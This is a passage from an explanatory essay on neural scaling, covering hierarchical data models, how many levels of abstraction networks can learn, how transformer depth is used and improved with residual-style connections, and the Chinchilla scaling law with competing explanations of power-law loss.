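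Cagnetta and Wyart found that, on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, the training-set size at which the loss stopped improving depended on how much preceding text the model could see. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) later used two measurements of the text to predict how fast the loss falls with more data. The measurements are how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance and how much the uncertainty about the next token falls with additional context. The predictions matched models trained on Wikipedia text and on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories. This is good evidence that more data reveal longer-range structure, but weaker evidence for levels, because the prediction doesn't assume a hierarchy.

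Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, tested trees on text more directly. They built a model that merges neighbouring tokens step by step, so that a window of 8 tokens takes three levels and a window of 32 takes five. On TinyStories, for windows of up to about 8 tokens, it predicted the next token about as well as appears possible. For longer windows it fell behind deep transformers with the same number of parameters, though it kept improving as its capacity grew. The gap could mean that longer passages don't fit such a simple tree, but Das and colleagues note that they may not have found the best way to train the model.

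Cagnetta and colleagues roughly checked the formula against CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. If the photographs have three levels and 5 to 15 rules per feature, the formula gives 1,250 to 33,750 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. With four levels, it gives 6,250 to about 506,000. These ranges overlap, so we can't infer how many levels a photograph has from the amount of data a network needs.

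The model is much tidier than real data. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) notes that the basic version of the model makes all rules equally likely, so no valid input is rarer than another. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) lists its assumption that all data have the same depth as a limitation. Real grammar is also recursive, since a sentence can contain another sentence that follows the same rules. The formula applies to levels that bring new rules, so a learner doesn't need eight times the data for each extra layer of nesting.

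### Predicting one's own summaries

The cost of a level also depends on what the network has to predict. According to Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, a network that predicts hidden tokens from the surrounding ones needs about $v\,m^{L+1}$ examples. They compared this with a network that predicts its own internal summaries of the hidden part. Such a network needs only about

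$$v\,m^3$$

examples, however many levels there are. With eight features per level, eight rules per feature and rules that produce three features each, this comes to about 4,096 examples. Predicting tokens would take about two million for five levels and 134 million for seven. (These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors.)

The saving comes from predicting high-level features from nearby features instead of from tokens. Many random choices separate a token from a high-level feature, so the token is a poor clue to it. Once the network has worked out the features at the first hidden level, it can use them to predict their neighbours on that level, which is no harder than the original task with tokens. It can then repeat this at the next level. It still needs labelled examples to learn the class labels at the top, but only about $vm$, or 64 here.

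Korchinski and colleagues proved the result for a clustering procedure and confirmed it with a neural network on data with three to seven levels. They found that data2vec, an existing training method, needed the same number of examples on data with four levels. In data2vec, one copy of the network receives the whole input, and a second copy receives it with 15 percent of the positions hidden and learns to predict the first copy's internal activity at those positions. Ordinary transformers of the same size, trained on the same data to predict hidden tokens, needed the larger number of examples.

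If this carries over to natural data, extra levels could require far less data than the formula for labelled examples implies. So far the experiments have used only the artificial grammar, with its fixed tree and unambiguous rules. Korchinski and colleagues propose comparing the two kinds of training on real data sets of increasing size. They also note that frontier language models train on $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ tokens, over 100,000 times what a child encounters, and ask whether the brain learns so efficiently because it predicts its own activity. If so, adding levels to a machine that learns from tokens could help less than adding them to a brain.

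### Levels people have not reached

Hawkins and Kurzweil assume that there is more structure to find. Mathematics gives this some support. People began with numbers, then moved on to functions, which turn one number into another, and then to operators, which turn one function into another. This sequence has no obvious last step. Students need years to get that far, so human lifespan and memory, rather than mathematics itself, may limit how many levels people learn.

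On the other hand, Simon's reasoning suggests that even a very large system needs only a few levels. If each unit has ten parts, ten levels are enough for a system of ten billion elements. Simon also left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic or it only looks hierarchic because we fail to notice the rest. Systems in which everything affects everything else might be beyond human memory and calculation. A larger machine could perhaps handle some of them through greater storage and computation, but extra levels would not help much.

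The number of examples needed limits how many levels a machine can learn from the bottom up. With $n_c = m = 8$, ten levels would take 8.6 billion labelled examples, and ten times as much data would add only about one more level. The stock of human text is also limited. But a machine doesn't have to start at the bottom. Ren and colleagues point out that the model is easy to learn if the learner can see the intermediate symbols, and textbooks give people something similar by naming the concepts of each level. A machine that started with today's scientific concepts and looked for two more levels above them would need about $8 \times 8^2 = 512$ examples in the model, provided that our concepts are the right ones to build on.

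The more serious worry is that higher levels may leave no clues in the data. People presumably found the levels with the clearest clues first. If the remaining levels are like the data in which every pair was equally common in every class, a deeper machine would do little better than we do.

Measurements of text could provide some evidence of how many levels there are. If more context stopped reducing uncertainty about the next token, higher levels would not improve prediction further, although a level that matters for science might hardly affect the next token. A new proof by a machine would be weak evidence of a higher level, because the machine might have combined known ideas in a longer chain than people can manage. A new concept that shortened many proofs at once would be much stronger evidence, especially if shallower systems trained on the same data failed to find it.

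### Data a machine makes for itself

A machine could also try to produce the examples it lacks, but generating more data of the kind it already knows wouldn't help. A network that has learned three levels of a grammar can write any number of strings that follow the rules of those levels, but the strings contain no information about the rules of a fourth.

The machine would need far fewer examples if something outside it could check its guesses. Suppose that, in the Random Hierarchy Model, it could write any input and be told the correct label. It could then replace one pair with another and see whether the label changed. If the label stayed the same in many different inputs, the pairs would almost certainly be synonyms. Each level has only 64 pairs to sort into eight groups, so even ten levels would take tens of thousands of tries, compared with 8.6 billion examples for a machine that had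 to learn from whatever inputs it received.

Some subjects have such a check. The rules of a board game determine who has won, a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof, and running a program shows what it does. In these fields a machine can make as many examples as its computing power allows, so the case for going beyond human levels is strongest there. In biology and medicine, most answers have to come from experiments that can take weeks or years, so the supply of examples would probably limit the number of useful levels well before the size of the machine did.

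## What happens when networks are made deeper

Even with enough data, a network has to learn to use its layers. For many years engineers couldn't train very deep networks. They can now, but in ordinary language models most of the added layers make small, similar corrections, and each further layer lowers the loss by less. Newer designs get more out of the same number of layers, which suggests that part of the problem is how engineers connect them.

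### Getting a signal back to the first layer

Training shifts each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that parameter. A parameter in the first layer affects the error only through all the later layers, so its gradient contains one factor for each of them. If every factor is 0.9, then

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$$

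and the first layer of a hundred-layer network hardly learns. This is the vanishing gradient problem. Factors above 1 cause the opposite trouble. At 1.1 per layer, the gradient grows almost 14,000-fold over a hundred layers, and training breaks down.

In 2015 He and colleagues found that a plain image-recognition network could make more errors after they added layers, even on the images it had trained on. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if the extra layers had passed their input on unchanged, but training did not produce this solution. He and colleagues introduced residual networks, which make the solution easy to learn. Their layers add a correction to their input, so a correction of zero leaves the input unchanged. Fahim and Karim recount in *The Depth Delusion* (2026) that image-recognition networks grew from eight layers in 2012 to 152 with this design.

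The shortcut around each layer also preserves the gradient, because each factor becomes 1 plus the slope of the layer's correction. Suppose that half of a hundred layers have a slope of 0.1 and the other half a slope of −0.1. A plain network would multiply the slopes themselves and shrink the gradient by a factor of $10^{100}$. In a residual network the product is

$$(1.1 \times 0.9)^{50} \approx 0.61$$

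The Kimi Team explains in *Attention Residuals* (2026) that multiplying out such factors always produces a term equal to 1, which represents a direct path from the error back to any layer.

Transformers also rescale the numbers that pass between layers. The original design rescaled the running total after adding each correction, which could make gradients unstable. Most current models use Pre-LN, which rescales only the copy that goes into each layer and leaves the shortcut unchanged. DeepNorm, a method from 2022, keeps the original order but, in a network of $L$ layers, multiplies the shortcut by $(2L)^{1/4}$ and many of the starting weights by $(8L)^{-1/4}$. For 1,000 layers these factors are about 6.7 and 0.11, so each layer changes its input very little at first. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits DeepNorm with stable training of transformers with up to thousands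 of layers.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, may not suit a deep network if it was chosen for a shallow one. CompleteP, which Dey and colleagues published in 2025, shrinks each layer's correction in proportion to the total number of layers. Engineers can then tune the learning rate on a shallow network and keep it for a deeper one.

A network can train well even if its later layers contribute little. In a Pre-LN transformer, each layer adds a correction to a running total. As the total grows, each new correction makes up a smaller share of it. If all corrections had the same size and direction, the tenth would be a tenth of the total and the hundredth a hundredth. Later layers can compensate by producing larger corrections, but the Kimi Team warns that this can destabilise training. The team also cites evidence that engineers can remove a significant fraction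 of a model's layers with minimal harm.

### Abstraction, refinement or averaging

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare three accounts of how language models use their layers. (The serial scaling hypothesis comes from a different Liu.)

- Compositional assembly: each layer builds more abstract features out of those below it, as in the hierarchy that Hawkins and Kurzweil describe.
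- Procedural assembly: the layers move the model's internal state along a smooth path, and more layers mean smaller, more accurate steps.
- Ensemble averaging: many layers attempt roughly the same correction, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel out.

The three accounts predict different behaviour. If layers build up abstractions, simple inputs should stop changing early, while difficult ones should keep changing in later layers. A deeper network's early layers should also resemble those of a shallower one, with the added layers forming new abstractions on top. Under the other two accounts, nearly all inputs should keep changing through every layer, and each layer of a deeper network should do less.

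Liu and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of openly available language models of different sizes. They ran 4,800 web documents, about two million tokens, through the models. For each token, they measured the angle by which every layer turned the internal state, a long list of numbers that defines a direction. In a model with 24 layers and 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees and the middle layers by roughly 26 degrees each. About 99.6 percent of tokens followed this even pattern. The other 0.4 percent stopped changing early, but the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents, so they didn't stop simply because they were easy inputs.

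In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the state less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, so a similar amount of change was spread over more layers. Liu and colleagues found much the same in Qwen2.5 and OPT models, except in OPT's last layer. They conclude that most layers don't build abstractions one level at a time.

The changes made by neighbouring layers also pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Under smooth refinement, each change should point in much the same direction as the one before, so this supports averaging instead.

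An angle measures only how far a layer moves the state, and even a small movement could be an essential step in a calculation. Liu and colleagues accept that their data fit a weaker kind of composition, in which groups of layers share a job and different groups have different jobs. In their example, a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters should continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They scrambled the building's name, which made the model fail, and then restored the original internal state at one place at a time. Restoring it in either of two separate regions corrected the answer. An earlier group of layers seems to gather what the model has stored about the Space Needle, and a later group seems to pick out the city.

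A model might therefore have only a few levels of processing, with many layers on each. Adding layers would then mostly enlarge the groups.

### Half the error for twice the layers

If layers average out each other's errors, we can estimate how quickly the loss should fall as layers are added. If each of $\ell$ layers contributes a random error of size $1/\ell$, the errors partly cancel and add up to about $\sqrt{\ell} \times 1/\ell = 1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should be proportional to $1/\ell$. Doubling the number of layers should halve it.

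To check this on real models, Liu and colleagues used results reconstructed from the Chinchilla study of 2022, whose researchers had trained language models of many sizes. They split the loss into four parts:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{a}{m^{p}} + \frac{b}{\ell^{q}} + \frac{c}{D^{r}}$$

The first term, $L_0$, is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms shrink as the width $m$, the number of layers $\ell$ and the amount of training data $D$ grow, and the fit sets the remaining constants. The fit excludes the 40 results with the highest loss, mostly from early in training, and uses the other 203. The exponent for depth was 1.2 ± 0.3, compared with 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. Leaving the first and last layers, which behave differently, out of the layer count gave a depth exponent of 1.1 ± 0.2.

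The uncertainty in the exponent is considerable. An exponent of 0.9 would mean that doubling the layers removes 46 percent of the depth-limited loss, while 1.5 would mean 65 percent. The deeper Chinchilla models are also wider, which makes it hard to separate the effects of depth and width. As a second check, Liu and colleagues refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the data and got 1.01 ± 0.02. It isn't clear why this figure is so much more precise than the main one. They also proposed the formula rather than deriving it, although it predicted results held back from the fit to within about 0.4 percent on average.

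An invented case shows what an exponent of 1 means. Suppose the depth-limited part of the loss is 0.10 in a model with 48 layers, and the width stays the same as the model gets deeper:

| Layers | Depth-limited loss | Layers added | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.10 | | |
| 96 | 0.05 | 48 | 0.05 |
| 192 | 0.025 | 96 | 0.025 |
| 384 | 0.0125 | 192 | 0.0125 |

Each doubling of depth adds twice as many layers as the last but brings half the improvement, so the average benefit of a new layer falls to a quarter. Going from 48 to 96 layers would raise the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token by about 5 percent, for instance from 0.50 to 0.525. Infinitely many layers would raise it by only about 10.5 percent from its value at 48 layers.

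The same formula gives a rule for balancing depth against width. The number of parameters grows roughly as $m^2\ell$, because doubling the width quadruples the connections in every layer. With both exponents at 1, the loss is lowest for a given number of parameters when the width-limited part is twice the depth-limited part. In the example, that would be 0.20 and 0.10 for the model with 48 layers. There are then three ways to spend twice as many parameters:

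| Change | Width-limited loss | Depth-limited loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Twice as deep | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 1.41 times as wide | 0.141 | 0.100 | 0.241 |
| 1.26 times as deep and as wide | 0.159 | 0.079 | 0.238 |

Enlarging both width and depth is best, but only slightly better than enlarging width alone. Under this rule, width and depth should grow in proportion. They roughly do in the three largest GPT-3 models, but in the Chinchilla models depth grew more slowly, as about the two-thirds power of width.

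### Learning from a deeper network

Smooth refinement can also produce a loss that falls as a power of depth, so Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks on tasks where they knew which kind of process the networks had to learn. A fixed "teacher" network with 128 layers turned random inputs into probabilities over 128 possible answers. "Student" networks with 6 to 48 layers of the same width learned to reproduce these probabilities.

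In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so its internal state followed a smooth path. Once training had converged, the student's loss was roughly proportional to $1/\ell^3$, where $\ell$ is its number of layers, so doubling the depth cut the loss to about one eighth. A calculation for smooth paths gives the same result. Each layer approximates a short stretch of the path with an error of about $1/\ell^2$, the errors of the $\ell$ layers add randomly to about $1/\ell^{3/2}$, and squaring that total gives $1/\ell^3$.

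In the other version, each layer of the teacher had its own random weights, so the teacher's path was jagged and a student with fewer layers couldn't follow it step by step. The student's loss fell in inverse proportion to its depth. Like Pythia's layers, the student's layers made updates of similar size, which were smaller in deeper networks and pointed in unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues therefore think averaging is probably the explanation for language models too.

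Unfinished training could also produce an exponent near 1 in a language model. The students with a smooth teacher had such an exponent before training had converged, and training was especially slow when the teacher strongly favoured a few answers. Text often has an obvious next word, so a language model could be slow to converge for the same reason. The unrelated directions of neighbouring updates are evidence against this explanation, but Liu and colleagues say they can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

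### Counting the layers that matter

Other researchers have tried to measure effective depth, the number of layers that contribute distinct steps to a result. In 2025, Csordás, Manning and Potts reported that layers in the second half of language models mostly refine what the model has already computed instead of combining it into something new. They suggested this may be why adding layers brings diminishing returns.

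In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) applied similar methods to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One measure compares the direction of each layer's correction with that of the running total. In roughly the first half of a model, corrections tend to remove something from the total, and later they tend to strengthen what is already there. By this measure, the effective depth is the layer where this changes. Two other measures use the prediction the model would make if it stopped at each layer. One is based on the layer where the difference from the final prediction has fallen below half its maximum, and the other on the layer where the five most likely tokens begin to match the final ones.

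For the versions of Qwen2.5 trained to follow instructions, the results on school word problems were:

| Parameters | Layers | Direction of corrections | Half the difference gone | Likeliest tokens match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 32 | 41 | 45 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 | 58 | 60 |

About 70 percent of the layers in every model are effective when judged by the direction of corrections. Hu and colleagues interpret this as larger models spreading the same pattern of work over more layers. But the number of effective layers still rises from 20 to 46, so the added layers do have some effect. The measures also give different estimates of how much depth is wasted. The last measure indicates that the 32-billion-parameter model's answer is still settling in layer 60 of 64.

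Effective depth hardly changed with the difficulty of the task. Measured by the direction of corrections, the largest model in the table had an effective depth of 43 when completing everyday descriptions, 46 on school word problems and 43 on problems from a mathematics competition. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning didn't use more of their layers either. Their better results probably come from the written steps themselves.

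Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small reasoning model, the measure based on half the difference gave an effective depth of 1 on the word problems but 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. A flaw in the measure seems more likely to explain this gap than a real change in how the model works.

### Can a model be too deep?

Liu and colleagues' formula implies that another layer always helps a little, but Fahim and Karim argue that beyond a certain depth it does harm. They trained 30 Pre-LN transformers with between 27 million and about 7 billion parameters. At a width of 512, the loss fell from 3.945 with two layers to 3.435 with 16. It rose to 3.468 with 24 layers, although that model had 25 percent more parameters, and was 3.441 with 32.

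They also compared models of roughly equal size but different depths and widths. Among models with about a billion parameters, one with 24 layers had a loss of 2.821 and one with 80 narrower layers had a loss of 2.978. At about 3 billion parameters, 40 layers did best. At about 7 billion they tried only two models, and the loss was 0.12 lower with 32 layers than with 64, although the 64-layer model had 7 percent fewer parameters and used 10 percent less computation in training.

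Fahim and Karim attribute the harm to gradients that weaken on the way back to the first layers. They conclude that the best depth grows as training compute to the power 0.12, and the best width as compute to the power 0.34. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would then be about 10 times wider but only 2.3 times deeper.

However, they derived the exponent of 0.12 from two exponents in an earlier scaling law, not from their 30 models, but putting those two values into their printed formula gives 0.28 for both depth and width. The derivation also assumes that the model is below the harmful depth. Under that assumption, their loss formula depends only on the total number of parameters, so it predicts the same loss for all shapes with the same total.

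Their estimate for the largest models is no firmer. They approximate the critical depth as 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, which gives about 23 layers for GPT-3. GPT-3 has 96, so they suggest it may be about four times too deep. The same formula gives limits of 18, 19 and 20 layers for their own best models at 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but those models have 24, 40 and 32. They also report that the width raised to the power 0.44 describes the weakening of gradients much better than the logarithm does. Starting from their limit of about 15 layers at a width of 512, that power law would allow GPT-3 about 62 layers. The extrapolation therefore depends heavily on the formula, and it goes far beyond the largest model they trained.

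Training conditions could also explain some of the harm. Fahim and Karim used one learning rate for every model and trained each only once. If that rate suited the shallower models better, the deeper ones would have done worse for a reason that has little to do with depth. They note that methods for stabilising deep networks might raise the critical depth.

### Connections that reach further back

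Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tuning the learning rate for each design. They trained transformers with about 400 million parameters and between 16 and 70 layers on 8 billion tokens each, making the layers narrower as they added more. They tested ten ways of connecting and rescaling layers, and two kept improving with depth.

One of these is attention residuals, the Kimi Team's design. A standard residual network gives every layer the plain sum of all earlier corrections. With attention residuals, a layer instead receives a weighted mixture of the earlier layers' outputs:

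$$h_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $v_0$ is the input to the network, the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The weights depend on the token being processed, so a layer could take most of its input from layer 3 for one token and from layer 40 for another. This lets a late layer use an early result that would be hard to pick out of a plain sum.

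The other design, hyper-connections, uses several running totals instead of one (four in these experiments). Each layer learns how to read from the totals, mix them and write back to them, so an early result can stay in one total while later layers work on another.

Wang and colleagues measured the following losses on text that the models hadn't seen:

| Design | 16 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
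| Standard Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

The two newer designs continued to improve up to 70 layers, and their deeper versions were generally also better at predicting text in coding, science and mathematics. The standard design got worse with depth, as Fahim and Karim found, but only by 0.023 between 16 and 32 layers. Wang and colleagues had tuned the learning rate, so a poor choice of rate can't explain that result.

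The researchers also tested whether the layers did distinct work by removing one layer and measuring how much this changed what later layers did. In the last three quarters of the 32-layer models, the effect passed a fixed threshold for about 1 percent of layer pairs in the standard design, 7 percent with hyper-connections and 16 percent with attention residuals. Swapping two layers changed the loss by more than 15 percent for 8 percent of pairs in the standard design, 35 percent with hyper-connections and 46 percent with attention residuals. If layers only averaged similar corrections, their order should hardly matter, so the newer designs seem to use depth differently.

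Both designs have variants that need fewer computing resources or are more stable, but these variants lost this advantage. Block attention residuals store only a sum for each group of layers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this variant did best with 20 layers and got worse with more. Until the first group was complete, its layers made little use of each other's results and kept using the original input instead. In the deepest version tested, this affected 8 of the 32 layers. A constrained form of hyper-connections, meant to make large models easier to train, did best with 24 layers. Its four running totals became nearly identical, so they no longer kept different results separate.

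Developers of large models have good reasons to choose the variants. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large language model, explains that a simple implementation of full attention residuals would need three times as much memory for the intermediate results that training has to keep, so its model uses the block version. Kimi K3 also uses the block version, according to Wang and colleagues. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs with 500 million parameters, the unconstrained form of hyper-connections was unstable, and at 1.6 billion it showed no clear benefit from depth. Full attention residuals still improved with depth at that size, but the team tested only three shapes.

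*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) found that attention residuals can do harm. In a model with about a billion parameters and 36 layers, the full version raised perplexity ($e$ to the power of the loss, so lower is better) from 29.70 to 33.36. The most likely reason this differs from the Kimi Team's result is that this version mixed accumulated totals, whereas the Kimi Team's mixes the separate outputs of layers. A modified design kept the ordinary running total and added access to individual contributions. It lowered perplexity to 29.13, but its advantage over the standard network shrank from 4.9 percent at 220 million parameters to 1.9 percent at a billion, so it may not matter much in large models.

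Several groups have reported that such connections save computation. The Kimi Team found that the block version reached the same loss as a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), which compares designs at four model sizes, reports that attention residuals save compute by an average factor of 1.35, and its own design by 1.58. *Depth Memory* (2026) treats the layers' outputs as entries in a memory of fixed size, which avoids storing all of them, and reports lower perplexity than attention residuals at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. These savings don't show that a deeper model would do better still, which researchers can test only by varying the depth, as Wang and colleagues did.

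### Is depth itself the problem?

The ten designs did not all stop improving at about the same number of layers, so depth alone doesn't explain the diminishing returns. At least part of the problem comes from the way standard transformers connect their layers.

The improvement was small, however. With attention residuals, going from 16 to 32 layers lowered the loss by 0.033, which raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 3 percent. Wang and colleagues also kept the number of parameters equal but let the amount of computation vary. To process a text of 4,096 tokens, models with 16 layers needed about 3.0 trillion FLOP, and those with 70 layers needed 4.4 trillion. With the same computation as a deeper model, a shallower one could have been wider.

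Average loss may also be a poor test of what depth can do. Predicting the next word often takes only a recalled fact or a familiar phrase, and a long chain of steps won't improve those predictions. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on long chains, so a model that tracked such chains perfectly might have only a slightly lower average loss. The cup game does need a long chain, and ordinary transformers learned to use additional layers for it.

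Networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually have only a few layers. In 2025 Kevin Wang and colleagues trained residual networks with up to 1,024 layers to reach goals in simulated environments, and found that greater depth could enable behaviour that shallower networks hadn't learned. This shows that a thousand layers can be useful for some tasks as well as trainable, though the programs had to control simulated bodies and objects, so it doesn't show that a language model would benefit from as many.

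The data may set a limit too. In the Random Hierarchy Model, a network needs only about as many layers as the data have levels. If a language model can learn just a few levels from the available text, most of its layers may have no use except averaging, however engineers connect them. Researchers could test this by training networks with attention residuals on artificial data with a known number of levels, then adding layers beyond that number. If the extra layers still did distinct work and lowered the loss, present designs would be the limit. If they only averaged, better connections would not be enough, and a deeper network would also need data with more levels for it to learn.

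## What happens when networks are made larger

Developers who add layers to a network usually also increase its width and training data. A formula they use to estimate the effect predicts that a language model with a thousand times the training compute would still have about a third of the loss that a perfect model could avoid. How much this improvement matters depends on the use, because a small gain in accuracy at each step can let a model complete much longer tasks.

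### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They described the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data. (The formula in the previous section splits the size term into width and depth.)

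Their published constants for this formula were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their refit gave $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$ and $B = 2085.43$, with exponents of 0.3478 for size and 0.3658 for data.

The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse. The old constants implied that the best model for a given amount of computation is trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

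Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOP, so on a fixed budget, doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens. Because the two exponents are nearly equal, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens for the same increase in compute.

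Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule with Chinchilla, a model that used the same compute as an earlier one called Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters. The refitted formula gives these losses:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

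The difference in loss is only 0.026, but Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. So a small change in average loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run. By the refitted formula, a model with 45 percent of Chinchilla's parameters and 2.2 times its data would use the same training compute and have a reducible loss only 5 percent higher.

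### What a thousand times the compute buys

When size and data grow together, the reducible loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/6. (The refit implies an exponent of about −0.18 and the original fit about −0.15.)

| Compute | Reducible loss left |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 68% |
| 64 times | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 32% |
| 1 million times | 10% |

Increasing size brings diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase removes 32 percent of the remaining reducible loss. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157, so the first tenfold increase would remove 0.050, the second 0.034 and the third 0.023, and each would take ten times the resources of the one before.

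The gains look even smaller when measured by the probability a model assigns to the correct next token. Chinchilla's loss corresponds to a typical probability of 13.9 percent. A thousand times the compute would raise it to about 15.5 percent, and a perfect model would reach only 16.2 percent.

The returns are much worse if only the network grows. A model with a thousand times as many parameters as Chinchilla but the same training data would still have 53 percent of Chinchilla's reducible loss, and an infinitely large one would have 48 percent. If the formula applied to Kurzweil's trillion recognisers, most of their potential would go to waste unless they also had far more experience to learn from.

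A better design could lower the whole curve without making it steeper. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents for size and data are both fixed at one third for a broad class of networks, and that changes in architecture or data affect only the constants $A$ and $B$. It presents this as a hypothesis that still needs full verification. Exponents of one third give exactly the power −1/6 for compute. If the hypothesis is right, a design that reduced both constants by 32 percent would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, but the next tenfold increase would still remove only 32 percent of what remained.

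### A finer map or a longer list of skills

Researchers don't agree on why the loss follows a power law, and the explanations lead to different expectations for much larger systems.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) compares learning to mapping a surface. Each input is a point on the surface, and the surface's dimension, $d$, is the number of independent, task-relevant ways inputs can vary. The network divides the surface into small regions and approximates each with a flat patch. Halving the width of the regions takes $2^d$ times as many regions, and so $2^d$ times as many parameters.

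If the regions have width $s$, the gap between a flat patch and the curved surface shrinks as $s^2$. The loss grows with the square of the gap, so it shrinks as $s^4$. Since $N$ grows as $s^{-d}$, this gives

$$L \propto N^{-4/d}$$

Increasing the number of parameters 16-fold would reduce the loss to a sixteenth of its original value with four dimensions, but only to 76 percent with 40.

Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this relation in small networks that learned from a teacher network with between 2 and 19 input features. For language models, the exponent known at the time implied 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. This difference is consistent with the theory because $4/d$ is a lower bound on the exponent, and a network can improve faster if the data have a simple structure. But the bound is so loose that it is of little use for predicting how quickly a language model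 should improve.

On this account, a much larger network makes finer distinctions of the same kind. Progress should stay smooth over an enormous range of sizes, because with 40 dimensions, halving the width of the regions takes about a trillion times as many parameters. Sharma and Kaplan do mention that something new could appear if the surface were very thin in some directions, like a pancake. Only very large networks could detect its thickness, and they would start to use differences that smaller ones had missed.

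*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests instead that a network learns many separate skills and facts, called quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. If the usefulness of the $k$th skill falls as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then once a network has learned the first $n$ skills, the loss from the rest is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. A network with ten times as many parameters has room for ten times as many skills, so the loss falls as a power of the network's size.

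With the refitted exponent of about 0.35, the network that is ten times larger would have 45 percent of the smaller one's size-limited loss, and the last skill it learned would be about 22 times rarer than the last skill the smaller one learned. A rare skill hardly affects the average loss, but somebody could still need it. Finding an error in a proof is one example, since few sentences on the web require it.

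Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way. It had 500 subtasks, some much more common than others, and each was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, at a certain size or amount of data, while their average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, however, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, so most predictions would have to draw on many skills at once. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 of a small model's predictions by the parameters involved. Group size fell with rank to the power −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2.

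The simplest version of this theory predicts that the exponent for data is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, or 0.26 if the exponent for size is 0.35, but Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps. That makes the exponents for size and training equal, which is closer to the published values, although the paper doesn't claim the model fully describes them. The theory could also apply outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the frequencies of positions in the board games Connect Four and Pentago also follow a power law.

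A third possibility is that larger networks mostly store the same features with less interference. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) finds that this makes the loss inversely proportional to width. If the depth-limited loss is also inversely proportional to depth, and width and depth grow together, the number of parameters $N$ grows as the cube of the width and the loss falls as $N^{-1/3}$, which is close to the exponent in the refit.

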